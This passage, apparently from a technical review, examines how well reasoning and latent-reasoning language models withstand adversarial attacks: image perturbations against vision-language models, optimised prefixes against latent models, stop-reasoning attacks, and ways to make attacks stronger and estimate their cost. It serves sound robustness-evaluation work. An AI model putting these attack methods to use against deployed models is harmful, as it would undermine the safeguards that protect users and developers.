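The likely reason is that the images came from other models. Schlarmann and colleagues found that images optimised against another VLM with a CLIP encoder cut the original LLaVA's caption score to 25.5 at 4/255, while LLaVA with FARE scored 115.9 on the same images. A white-box attack within the same bound reduced the FARE version's score to 31.0. FARE therefore stops many transfer attacks but fails against an attacker who has its weights.

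White-box attacks do harm Delta2, and it also gained the most from the repeated sentences under those attacks. However, no model wrote a chain of thought in those experiments.

### Up to thousands of reasoning tokens in InternVL

McDonald and colleagues also tested a model trained to reason at length, InternVL 3.5 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as its language model. They applied FARE to its image encoder, using two PGD steps per image, and added a second loss term to keep the embeddings of clean images close to the originals. They trained the main version for 4,500 iterations of 24 images each, about 108,000 images in total, on a machine with four H100 processors.

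The prompt listed all 163 labels that occur in Attack-Bard. Budget forcing fixed the number of reasoning tokens. The program then inserted "Final answer" and allowed five more tokens, so the model could not continue reasoning in its answer. McDonald and colleagues averaged 30 evaluations at each budget. Longer reasoning improved accuracy on attacked images significantly with the FARE encoder but only a little with the original encoder.

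This comparison is better than LLaVA against Delta2 because the language model and encoder size stay the same. In one published example, the image shows a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. With 2,048 reasoning tokens, the model with the FARE encoder mentioned the snout 28 times and answered correctly. The model with the original encoder mentioned a snout four times, wrote that there was none, and answered incorrectly. The difference seems to come from what the language model received from the encoder, and mentioning the snout 28 times probably helped little more than mentioning it once.

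McDonald and colleagues repeated the encoder's training with several values of ε. The version trained with ε at 4 (presumably 4/255) was more accurate on attacked images with one reasoning token than versions trained at larger bounds, but its accuracy stayed nearly flat as reasoning increased. Among these versions, those that were more robust at the start gained less from reasoning, which is the opposite of what step 4 predicts.

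McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of the gain that reasoning could bring. Small perturbations are easier to resist, so in versions trained on them the optimiser reduced the attack term of the loss but did little to reduce the term for clean images. This lowered their clean accuracy. Only the versions with ε above 6 kept their clean accuracy, and all of them improved with more reasoning.

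That explanation is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis less useful as a guide. RICH can now account for both a rising curve, because robustness lets reasoning help, and a flat one, because training has already provided the gain. To be testable, it needs a rule that predicts before the test which will happen.

The curves could also be flat because these encoders recognize clean images less well and no longer provide enough detail for reasoning to use. Checking this requires clean accuracy at every reasoning budget, but McDonald and colleagues compare clean accuracy across the versions only at a budget of one reasoning token.

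The main version is an early checkpoint from the run with ε at 12, and McDonald and colleagues don't explain why they picked it. They evaluated the different bounds and stopping points on the same 200 images. If they chose the checkpoint because its curve rose clearly, the published gain is probably too large. Testing the chosen checkpoint on a fresh set of attacked images would avoid that problem.

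### Claude reasoning over other models' descriptions

In another experiment, McDonald and colleagues used separate models for vision and reasoning. Each version of LLaVA described the Attack-Bard images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, chose a label from the description alone, once with low effort and once with a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens.

For an attacked picture of an American coot, the original LLaVA described a "colorful abstract representation of a person swimming", and Claude chose "seashore" at both low and high effort. The FARE version described a black duck on a lake or pond, and Claude chose "drake" both times. Delta2 described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude chose "redshank" (a wading bird) at low effort and "American coot" at high effort.

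When Claude worked from the original LLaVA's descriptions, higher effort did not improve its results on attacked images across the whole set. With descriptions from a robust model, Claude at low effort did better than o1 had at its highest compute, although the two tests used different prompts.

The experiment clearly shows how a bad description limits reasoning, but its design makes that almost inevitable because Claude receives a short text and can't look at the picture again. The encoder's vectors in an ordinary VLM may still hold traces of the coot that the description leaves out, so this failure does not prove that reasoning inside a VLM would fail too.

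### A test that would separate the explanations

The evaluator needs two versions of one VLM, with encoders of the same size and resolution, only one of which is adversarially trained. The evaluator also needs a new attack on each encoder that lowers its score substantially. Both versions then answer the same questions about clean and attacked images at several forced budgets. Half the prompts include a security specification, such as an instruction to disregard faint noise and judge by overall shape, and the other half include a neutral sentence of the same length.

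| Explanation | Gain from reasoning on attacked images | Effect of the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning helps only on readable pictures | The readable share times the clean gain, for both encoders | None |
| RICH | More than that share for the trained encoder | Increases the gain, mainly for the trained encoder |
| Extra text disrupts the attack | Appears even with short reasoning | The neutral sentence works equally well |

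To limit the third effect, the evaluator can optimise white-box images again for each prompt and budget, or attack only the encoder.

The test also needs far more than 200 pictures. If answers change as often as they did for LLaVA and FARE, the test needs about 1,300 pictures, with one answer each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two gains.

### How many attacks justify the clean cost?

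Suppose adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by C points and raises accuracy on attacked images by G points. If a share q of incoming images are attacked, training improves overall accuracy when

$$q > \frac{C}{C + G}$$

On Attack-Bard, with a chain of thought in every case, FARE has a C of 11 and a G of 21 compared with the original LLaVA. More than 34% of the images would have to be attacked for FARE to do better overall. For Delta2, C is 9.5 and G is 28.5, so the threshold is 25%. Few services are likely to have that large a share of their images attacked.

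But an error on an attacked image may do much more harm than an ordinary mistake, because the attacker chose the error for a purpose. If the developer counts such an error as 100 times as bad, G in the formula becomes 100G, and the thresholds fall to about one image in 190 for FARE and one in 300 for Delta2.

McDonald and colleagues advise combining adversarial training with test-time defences, but they don't recommend adversarial training for every model because it lowers accuracy on clean inputs. They consider it most relevant to security applications. A developer already planning to train a new encoder may face a better trade-off, since the first stage of Wang and colleagues' method lowered VQAv2 accuracy by less than a point relative to the 336-pixel LLaVA. If C were 1 and G were 20, the threshold would be under 5%, even with all errors counted equally.

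## Testing models that reason in hidden vectors

Some experimental models do most of their reasoning by computing a short series of vectors, often about ten, instead of writing out a chain of thought before the answer. Researchers call this latent reasoning, and it is attractive mainly because it needs far less computation than a long chain. Chen and colleagues attacked eight such models and found them generally less robust than models that write out their reasoning. The gap is large, but the attacks may not have been equally strong against both kinds of model.

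### How a model reasons in vectors

After each token, a language model has a hidden state, a vector from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. Normally it picks a token and takes that token's embedding as its next input. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) instead fed the hidden state itself back in. These vectors are like soft tokens that the model makes itself, since they needn't match any word. After a fixed number of steps, the model returns to generating ordinary text.

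In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a model of the same name that reasons in six hidden vectors. They trained it so that its hidden state just before the answer resembled its state after reading a correct written solution.

### Why the vectors might be easier to disturb

Choosing a token removes small errors. Suppose a disturbance lowers the probability of "24" from 95% to 80%. A model that picks the likeliest token still writes "24", and its next input is exactly what it would have been without the disturbance. A latent model passes the disturbed vector on. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, work out how such errors build up. If each step multiplies an existing error by at most L and adds new random noise of variance σ² to each of the vector's d numbers, the expected squared error after M steps is at most

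$$d\sigma^2 \left(1 + L^2 + L^4 + \dots + L^{2(M-1)}\right)$$

For six steps, the sum in brackets is 2.6 if L is 0.8 and 18 if L is 1.2. For twelve steps, the sums are 2.8 and 178. Extra latent reasoning could therefore be almost harmless or very damaging, depending on whether the model's steps shrink or enlarge errors.

Zou and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the hidden states of GPT-2, a small language model, with six latent steps. Accuracy with written reasoning stayed level up to a threshold, while accuracy with latent reasoning fell immediately. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that writing some tokens between the latent steps made a model more resistant to such noise. But writing these tokens does not remove an attacker's text, which stays in the prompt throughout.

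Latent reasoning also makes the attacker's optimisation easier. No step involves choosing a token, so the gradient can run from the answer back through every vector to the input. Chen and colleagues' text attack uses this gradient. An attacker targeting a written chain has to fix the chain in advance, as with soft tokens. The same attack method may therefore work better on latent models even if their reasoning is no more fragile.

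### Prefixes of three or five tokens

For text, Chen and colleagues put a short prefix of real tokens in front of mathematics problems. They optimized the prefix to raise a chosen wrong answer's score relative to the correct answer's. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens, tries a sample of them and keeps the best. Each attack ran for up to 30 rounds with 40 candidate prefixes per round.

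The table shows accuracy in per cent on 300 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Each latent model appears below the written-reasoning model it was built from.

| Model | Reasoning | Clean | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | Share of clean accuracy kept with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Written | 40.67 | 30.22 | 25.33 | 62% |
| CODI | Latent | 56.00 | 7.78 | 3.89 | 7% |
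| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Written | 77.33 | 60.67 | 61.44 | 79% |
| CoLaR | Latent | 27.33 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 1% |

The other three latent text models kept between 2% and 17%. The prefixes rarely changed the problem itself. A language model used as a judge classified at most about 2% of the three-token prefixes, and none of the five-token ones, as able to change the right answer.

A second test does not depend on whether the optimisation was equally strong for each model. Chen and colleagues put the same 30 irrelevant facts, such as "A week has 7 days", in front of the problems for every model. On average, CODI answered 64% of the problems it had originally got right, compared with 73% for Llama. That gap is 9 points, compared with 55 points with optimised prefixes. CoLaR kept only 32%, compared with 86% for the DeepSeek model. Latent models therefore seem more fragile on this task,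 but CODI's near-total failure with optimised prefixes depended on an attack fitted to it.

CODI is especially sensitive to numbers. About 70% of the five-token prefixes optimised against it contained a number, compared with 1% of those optimised against Llama. When Chen and colleagues banned numbers from the prefixes, CODI kept 26% accuracy instead of 7.78%. This sensitivity may come from its training data as much as from its hidden vectors. Shen and colleagues trained CODI on solutions reduced to expressions such as 10 ÷ 5 = 2, so it may have learned to treat any number in the prompt as part of the calculation.

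### Text: the vectors change, and in some models this matters

Chen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a model's hidden vectors with and without the attack. For CODI on GSM8K, it was 0.76 under optimised prefixes, compared with 0.28 between unrelated problems. For RoT, another latent model, the figures were 0.94 and 0.84. Because RoT's vectors differ little between problems, its similarity under attack can't be compared directly with CODI's. The attack moved CODI's vectors by 33% of the usual difference between two problems, and RoT's by 40%. For the other three text models, the shift was between 30% and 49%.

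A large shift does not prove that the vectors caused the wrong answer, so Chen and colleagues swapped the reasoning between clean and attacked versions of the same problem. For comparison, they included Qwen3-0.6B, which writes out its reasoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Clean problem, clean reasoning | Clean problem, attacked reasoning | Attacked problem, attacked reasoning | Attacked problem, clean reasoning |
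|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 56.00 | 33.00 | 2.67 | 25.67 |
| CoLaR | 27.33 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 25.33 |
| RoT | 24.33 | 23.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 70.67 | 35.33 | 32.33 | 70.33 |

CoLaR's answers depend almost entirely on its vectors, so restoring the clean ones nearly undoes the attack. The attack must change RoT's answers some other way, because they hardly depend on its vectors.

CODI is in between, still solving 33% of the clean problems with attacked vectors. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that CODI solves about 30% with no latent steps, and Shen and colleagues got 30.9% from the same base model trained to answer directly. The attacked vectors thus seem about as useful to CODI as no vectors. The rest of the drop, from 33% to about 3%, occurs only when the prefix is in the prompt.

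Other tests also suggest that hidden vectors matter less than written reasoning in some models. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) swapped the reasoning between different multiple-choice questions. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 62.8% to 43.4% with written reasoning, but stayed at about 61% with latent reasoning. Resistance to such swaps isn't a strength if the model is ignoring its own reasoning.

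### Images: the vectors hardly change and hardly matter

Chen and colleagues used PGD within 4/255 to perturb the images given to three latent models. All three were built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was also tested as the written-reasoning baseline. V* contains questions about small details in pictures, and MMVP and MMStar are other sets of visual questions. The table gives clean and attacked accuracy in per cent, with the share of clean accuracy kept under attack in brackets.

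| Questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (written) | LVR (latent) | Monet (latent) | SkiLa (latent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 42.00 → 8.67 (21%) | 72.00 → 0.33 (0.5%) | 70.00 → 3.33 (5%) | 73.00 → 6.33 (9%) |
| MMVP | 72.67 → 10.89 (15%) | 70.67 → 3.33 (5%) | 68.67 → 3.78 (6%) | 68.67 → 1.78 (3%) |
| MMStar | 56.00 → 18.33 (33%) | 62.00 → 11.33 (18%) | 59.00 → 8.67 (15%) | 55.00 → 5.00 (9%) |

The written-reasoning model keeps the largest share of its accuracy every time, but still loses most of it. Some differences are uncertain because V* and MMStar had only 100 questions each. On MMStar, the 7-point gap between Qwen and LVR under attack has an unpaired 95% interval of about ±10 points.

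The latent models were no more sensitive to random noise than Qwen. On V*, they kept an average of 95–98% of their correct answers over 50 random patterns of the same size, compared with 92% for Qwen. If errors building up from step to step were the main problem, random noise should have hurt the latent models more.

This explanation fits the image models badly because their hidden vectors have little effect on their answers. On V*, Monet's vectors had a similarity of 0.99 between clean and attacked images and 0.95 between different questions, so they contain little about the question. LVR answered 72% of the clean V* questions correctly whether it used its own vectors, vectors from attacked images or zeros. On the attacked images, it scored 0% in all three cases. Monet relied on its vectors somewhat more, and its accuracy on clean images fell from 70% to 62% when they were replaced with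 zeros.

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, found much the same in LVR, Monet and two other models. On two sets of questions, every model stayed within two points of its original accuracy under at least one kind of meaningless replacement. They also found a likely reason for Monet's drop, which is that zeros are unusual inputs and can do harm even when the original vectors contributed nothing. On a third set, an early version of Monet fell from 76% to 41% with zeros but scored 78% when the program skipped the vectors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, set all of Monet's vectors to one fixed value, and its accuracy changed by no more than a point on three sets of questions.

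Viveiros and colleagues trace the problem to training. The models learn to produce vectors that represent a cropped part of the picture, which is already in their input, so they gain little from using the vectors. When the researchers hid that part of the picture during training and testing, a model scored 75% with the correct vectors and 59% with zeros in their place, so a model can learn to use visual vectors. But the image results for LVR and the others mostly come from models whose latent reasoning had little effect on the answer, so they don't show how robust a model would be if it did use its vectors.

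### Was the image attack equally strong against both kinds of model?

PGD must measure the wrong answer's score at some position in the text. Chen and colleagues chose the question's final punctuation mark, just before latent reasoning begins. This position works well for attacking LVR because the vectors that follow hardly affect the answer. But Qwen writes a chain of reasoning before it answers, so making "B" more likely as the next token doesn't ensure that its final answer will be B.

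Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen does better because it can revisit a misleading first impression as it writes. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit an attack aimed at the wrong position. In their swap test on attacked MMStar images, Qwen scored 18% with the chain it wrote for the attacked image and 52% with the chain it wrote for the clean one, so its answers depend heavily on the chain. The clean chain may state the answer, so this doesn't show that Qwen could still read the attacked image. An attack that targeted the chain or the answer after it might therefore do more damage.

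The evaluator could optimise the image against fixed chains from Qwen, or attack only the encoder. If training left the image encoder unchanged in all four models, an encoder-only attack could use the same images on all four.

Chen and colleagues also tested adversarial images made on one latent model against the other two. On questions that all three models had originally answered correctly, Monet scored 0% on V* but 97% on MMVP when given images made on SkiLa. They think image size may contribute to this difference, since V* images are much larger. They did not include Qwen, so the test doesn't show whether Qwen resists attacks not aimed at its own answer position.

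### The same base model with different training

Comparing each latent model with its base model controls for some differences, such as size and original training data. For text, the study includes base models only for CODI and CoLaR. SIM-CoT and PCCoT use GPT-2, and RoT uses a different Qwen model.

Even a matched pair of models differs in more than the form of reasoning. Chen and colleagues compared CODI, which had extra training on about 385,000 mathematics problems, with the general-purpose Llama model, which did not. That training could itself have made CODI easier to attack. Shen and colleagues trained two better controls from the same base model on the same problems. One writes out its reasoning and scores 61.6% on GSM8K, compared with 55.6% for CODI, and the other answers immediately.

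Attacking all three would help separate the causes. If the version that writes its reasoning also collapses, the training is probably the cause. If it holds up while CODI and the direct-answer version both collapse, written reasoning probably protects the model. CODI would have to do worse than the direct-answer version to show that the hidden vectors themselves add a weakness.

### Varying the number of latent steps

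Chen and colleagues compare forms of reasoning but do not vary the amount of latent reasoning within a model. Their comparison also does not separate the form of reasoning from its amount, because a written chain normally takes many more steps than six vectors. Cutting the written chains to a similar length would show how much of the difference comes from having less computation.

Cui and colleagues show that an evaluator can vary the amount of latent reasoning without retraining the model. They did this in four kinds of model by changing the number of vectors. Accuracy on GSM8K generally rose with more vectors, but on a set of logic puzzles most of the models did equally well with none. The experiments used only clean inputs, so they don't show how the number of vectors affects accuracy under attack.

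The closest evidence on robustness comes from *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), which covers models that pass their hidden state through the same layers repeatedly. Under random noise, models that received the prompt again on every pass were much more robust than those that kept it only in the hidden state. The number of passes did not predict robustness. Because the study compared different models under random noise, it does not show whether more passes would make any one of them more robust to an optimised attack.

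CoLaR would be a good model for the missing experiment. Its accuracy on GSM8K drops to nearly zero without its vectors, so it clearly relies on them, and it is already trained with different numbers of them. The evaluator would need a new prefix for each number of vectors. These prefixes would have to be weaker than those Chen and colleagues used, because those reduced CoLaR's accuracy to almost zero.

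## Checking that a low success rate is not the result of a weak attack

When an attack fails, either no permitted input would have worked or the search missed one that would have. We can't tell which from the success rate alone. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one that works. Many defences for image classifiers looked strong until somebody attacked them properly. Some of those defences made gradients less useful to the attacker, and reasoning has a similar effect.

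### Defences that broke the gradient

Gradient masking means that a model resists gradient attacks only because its gradients do not lead to the inputs that fool it. Those inputs still exist, and another method may find them. Athalye and colleagues speak of obfuscated gradients when the design of a defence makes masking unavoidable. They found three causes and a remedy for each:

- **Shattered gradients.** Some step in the computation, such as rounding, has no useful derivative. The attacker runs the real computation forwards but uses a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient.
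- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence makes random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice may be wrong for the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many choices.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence runs a network repeatedly on its own output, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control on the way back. The attacker reformulates the problem so that the gradient does not have to pass through the loop.

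Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine ICLR 2018 defences that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did not rely on obfuscated gradients and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at an ε of 0.031, about 8/255.

One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to keep 80% accuracy at the same ε. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to bring this down to 30%, well below adversarial training alone. The original results already gave reason to suspect that the white-box attack was weak, because images made on a different model had lowered accuracy further, to 67%. An attacker without the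 weights should not do better than one who has them if the white-box attack works properly.

### Nine defences that computed at test time

The closest precedent for longer reasoning is a group of image defences that also spend extra computation on every input. Some adjust the image to remove the perturbation before classification, and others adjust the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues attacked nine of these defences again, fitting the attack to each, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). The table gives six of the results on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 8/255. The last column shows the same classifier's accuracy under attack without the defence.

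| What the defence does | Inference time | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack | Without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts the picture until altered copies give similar outputs | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Restores structure that natural pictures share | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Makes the picture look unattacked to a second network | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
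| Raises the classifier's confidence in its first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Adds a layer that solves a differential equation | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |

All nine papers had overestimated the robustness of their defences. Five of the defences used a classifier that was already robust, and none improved on it. The noise-removing defence raised the robustness of an undefended classifier from 0% to 33.7%, so extra computation at test time can help. However, adversarial training improves robustness more and doesn't slow inference.

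The 51% originally reported for the first defence in the table came from a one-step attack on the classifier alone. Croce and colleagues attacked the whole procedure for 1,000 steps, averaging the gradients from the intermediate versions of the image.

Croce and colleagues also found an error caused by the software. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, returns the original image when it fails to find a successful perturbation. Evaluators who generate images against the undefended classifier and then test them on the defended one are therefore partly testing clean images. Tested this way, the differential-equation defence appeared to have an accuracy of 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues kept the most damaging version of every image, even if it hadn't fooled the undefended classifier, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

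A test of reasoning can go wrong in the same way if the evaluator optimises an image against short reasoning and reuses it against long reasoning. An optimiser that stops at the first wrong answer produces an image only just strong enough to fool the model, so almost any change in the model's behaviour may make the attack fail. In such a test, the optimiser should continue past the first success and save the strongest image it finds, even if none succeeds.

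### How reasoning gets in the attacker's way

Reasoning models have all three obstacles, though nobody added them as a defence. Choosing a token has no useful derivative, sampling makes the chain of thought random, and latent models feed their own output back in as input. Zaremba and colleagues avoided the first two by fixing the chain of thought before the attack, but the model may write a different one once the soft tokens are in its prompt.

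It is possible to write down the gradient of the attacker's real success rate without fixing the chain. With V for the soft tokens, x for the problem, c for a chain and a for the attacker's answer,

$$\nabla_V P(a \mid x, V) = \mathbb{E}_{c} \Big[ P(a \mid x, V, c) \, \nabla_V \big( \log P(c \mid x, V) + \log P(a \mid x, V, c) \big) \Big]$$

The average is over chains that the model writes with the current soft tokens in place. The attacker samples several chains, weights each by how likely it is to end in the attacker's answer, and makes the heavily weighted ones more probable. This can find soft tokens that cause a mistake halfway through the reasoning, which the fixed-chain method does not search for. However, nearly all the weights are close to zero until the attack sometimes works, so the estimate is very noisy at the start. An attacker could begin with fixed chains and switch to sampled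 ones once a few responses end in the attacker's answer.

### An early case with images

In *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) show how much a result can depend on fitting the attack to the reasoning. They used PGD to run three attacks on three open VLMs. At every step the model wrote a new response to the current image, so the loss applied to text the model had produced. The answer attack tries only to change the letter of the chosen answer. The rationale attack also pushes the chain of thought away from the one the model wrote for the clean image. The stop-reasoning attack makes the model skip the chain of thought and immediately give a wrong letter, even though the prompt asks for reasoning.

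The table shows accuracy in per cent on two sets of multiple-choice questions about pictures, ScienceQA and A-OKVQA.

| Model and questions | No chain, answer attack | Chain, answer attack | Chain, rationale attack | Chain, stop-reasoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 1.1 | 57.0 | 49.3 | 22.4 |
| LLaVA, A-OKVQA | 0.7 | 36.2 | 21.9 | 12.0 |
| MiniGPT4-7B, A-OKVQA | 0.8 | 16.1 | 29.1 | 2.9 |
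| OpenFlamingo, ScienceQA | 3.7 | 34.7 | 28.9 | 20.0 |

Under the answer attack, a chain of thought seems to raise LLaVA's accuracy on ScienceQA from 1% to 57%. The stop-reasoning attack removes about three-fifths of that gain. The remaining 21 points may be a real benefit of reasoning, or the attack may still be too weak. A model that skips its chain is nearly the same as a model without one, which the answer attack defeats almost every time. But the perturbation has to stop the reasoning and change the answer within the same ε, which is harder than changing the answer alone.

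The comparison with the first column also makes reasoning look better than it should, because Wang and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly with a chain of thought. Without one, OpenFlamingo answered only 35% of its ScienceQA questions correctly on clean pictures.

On MiniGPT4-7B, the rationale attack did worse than the simpler answer attack, so an attack whose loss covers more of the output is not always stronger. A test should therefore include both. If the test does not use budget forcing, the model decides how long to reason, so the test should also include the stop-reasoning attack.

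### Attacks made for a different level of compute

The human testers who attacked o1-preview produced 20 successful prompts at each of five compute levels. Zaremba and colleagues then tried each prompt at the other four levels. Prompts from other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level, and 30%, 21%, 20% and 19% of the time at successively higher levels. Testers who wrote new prompts for the highest level still eventually succeeded.

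Reasoning explains only part of the fall from 36% to 19%, because the prompts also differed between levels. The lowest reasoning level received only prompts that had succeeded against higher levels, while the highest received only prompts that had succeeded against lower ones.

The same problem can arise with gradient attacks. Suppose soft tokens optimised on 600-token chains succeed 60% of the time when the model reasons for 600 tokens and 15% of the time when it reasons for 2,500. If soft tokens optimised on the longer chains succeed 45% of the time at 2,500 tokens, the extra reasoning accounts for only 15 points of the 45-point drop. The other 30 come from using an attack made for shorter chains. An evaluator can detect this by testing the attack optimised at each reasoning length at every other length.

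### The checks, in order

Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it after the defence is final, uses everything known about the defence, and is limited only by the threat model. For a reasoning model, the defence includes the prompt, the compute setting and the rule for ending the reasoning chain. If the developer changes any of these after the test, the evaluator has to attack again. The following checks assume an adaptive attack.

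| Check | Sign that the attack is too weak | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Increase the steps, then ε | Success hardly rises, though many attacks still fail | A different step size or loss |
| 2. Allow a very large bound | Success stays well below 100% | Look for an error in the code or a blocked gradient |
| 3. Restart from several random points | Different runs succeed on different inputs | More restarts, counting an input as broken if any run breaks it |
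| 4. Optimise again at each level of compute | An attack made for another level does better than the one made for this level | New chains, or more steps at this level |
| 5. Plot the attacker's loss against the steps | The loss is still falling when the run ends | A longer run |
| 6. Try attacks made on other models | They succeed where the white-box attack failed | Start the white-box attack from the transferred input |

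The first check works because every image within a small bound is also within a larger one, so the best possible attack can't get worse as ε grows. McDonald and colleagues never broke Delta2 at 16/255 but often broke it at 64/255. Their attack can therefore work on this model, but 100 steps may still have been too few at the smaller bound.

Against o1, uncapped soft tokens did well on the second check because they soon succeeded almost every time. The norm cap makes optimisation harder, so the capped attack also needs the other checks. For images, the evaluator should use a prompt whose answer depends on the picture, unlike the prompt with the repeated sentence.

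The loss curve matters even when the attack never succeeds. In the test with the insulting sentence, the security specification seemed to help FARE at 100 steps, but the benefit had almost vanished by step 300, so an evaluator who stopped at 100 steps would have overestimated it. Delta2's loss with the specification stayed flat over the same steps, which can mean that the model is robust or that the optimiser is stuck. Restarting the attack from different points helps to distinguish these two explanations.

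Chen and colleagues provide an example for the last check. The published percentages imply that all three latent image models had answered the same 63 V* questions correctly before the attack. Monet still got two of them right under white-box attack, but only one on images made against LVR and none on images made against SkiLa. The difference is far too small to change the study's conclusions, but it proves that the white-box attack missed perturbations within the bound, and that Monet's robust accuracy on these questions is zero rather than the 3% measured with that attack.

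Athalye and colleagues list two further signs that are easy to check for. A one-step attack should not beat one with many steps, and trying 100,000 or more random perturbations should not find a success that the gradient attack missed. An attack can pass all of these tests and still be weaker than one developed later.

### What an attack costs

For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. (In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only those.) An attack step first processes the fixed text, which costs another 2N per token, and then computes the gradient back to the input, which costs 2N more. Training would need a further 2N for the gradients of the weights, but the attacker leaves these frozen. One step therefore costs 4N per token. For S steps on a chain of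 L tokens,

$$\frac{\text{cost of the attack}}{\text{cost of one answer}} = \frac{4N \times L \times S}{2N \times L} = 2S$$

The chain length cancels out if we ignore the prompt and attention, whose compute per token grows with the length of the text. The table is for a model with 20 billion parameters and an attack of 100 steps.

| Chain length | One answer | One attack step | 100 attack steps | Ratio of attack to answer |
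|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens | 2.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 4.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 4.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 200 |
| 2,500 tokens | 1.0 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 200 |

The ratio in time or money may be lower than 200, because a chip can process fixed text all at once but has to generate an answer token by token. The ratio is higher if the model writes a new chain at every step, as in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Each step then takes as much compute as three answers instead of two, so 100 steps take as much as 300 answers.

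The same number of steps therefore takes more compute on a longer chain. Taking 100 steps uses 4.2 times as much compute at 2,500 tokens as at 600, so the compute for 100 steps at 600 tokens is enough for only 24 steps at 2,500. In a grid with steps on the vertical axis, the attacker gets more compute in each column further to the right. If success still falls from left to right along a row, the defender's advantage is larger when measured in compute than the grid suggests.

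Suppose an attack needs 50 steps at 600 tokens and 200 steps at 2,500 tokens. The number of steps rises fourfold, but the attacker's compute rises almost 17-fold, from 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations. The defender's compute rises only 4.2-fold, so the defender has gained in terms of compute.

This depends on the gradient passing through the chain. An attack on the image encoder alone takes the same compute however long the model reasons. If the encoder has 0.3 billion parameters and processes 576 image patches, 100 steps take about 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations. That is about the compute needed to generate three answers of 600 tokens, or less than one answer of 2,500. If such an attack needed four times as many steps against the longer chain, the attacker's compute would rise fourfold and the defender's 4.2-fold, so neither would gain much of an advantage.

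Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Croce and colleagues, however, allow that a defender's extra computation could become a strength if it forces the attacker to do even more. By the formula above, a longer chain increases the defender's and the attacker's computation in the same proportion, so it meets this condition only if the attack also needs more steps.

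### Reusing an attack

The ratio of 200 applies to an attacker who optimises a new input for every query. Soft tokens that work on many problems spread their cost. If each step uses B training problems and the attacker then uses the result on M queries, the cost per attacked query, measured in answers, is

$$\frac{2SB}{M}$$

Optimising the attack for 100 steps on 20 training problems takes as much compute as generating 4,000 answers. If the attacker reuses the result on 4,000 queries, the attack takes as much compute per query as the defender uses to answer it, and over 100,000 queries it takes only 4% as much. Going from 600 to 2,500 tokens adds 7.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations to every answer the defender generates, whether or not the query is attacked. Even if the attacker runs a new 100-step optimisation for each attacked query, the defender's total extra compute exceeds the attacker's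 when fewer than one query in 200 is attacked.

An attacker can also divide compute between improving an input and sampling more responses to it, which is called a *sampling-aware* attack. In tests on text, *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that one optimisation step could take up to a hundred times as much compute as sampling a 256-token response. Attacks consistently made the best use of compute at or near 500 samples, the largest number tried. The models' robustness ranking also changed when the attacker could sample more than once.

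Steps in text attacks probably take so much compute because many of these attacks test a large number of candidate replacements. With 40 candidates per round, as in the prefix attacks by Chen and colleagues, a round takes about as much compute as generating 42 responses if each candidate needs a pass over text as long as a response. A step on soft tokens or an image takes only as much as two responses, so sampling more responses saves less compute there, but it can still be worthwhile. Suppose such an attack succeeds in 1% of responses after 100 steps. Another 100 steps would take as much compute as 200 responses, which give an 87% chance of at least one success. For an attacker who can keep trying, the extra steps would be as useful only if they raised the success rate per response from 1% to 87%.
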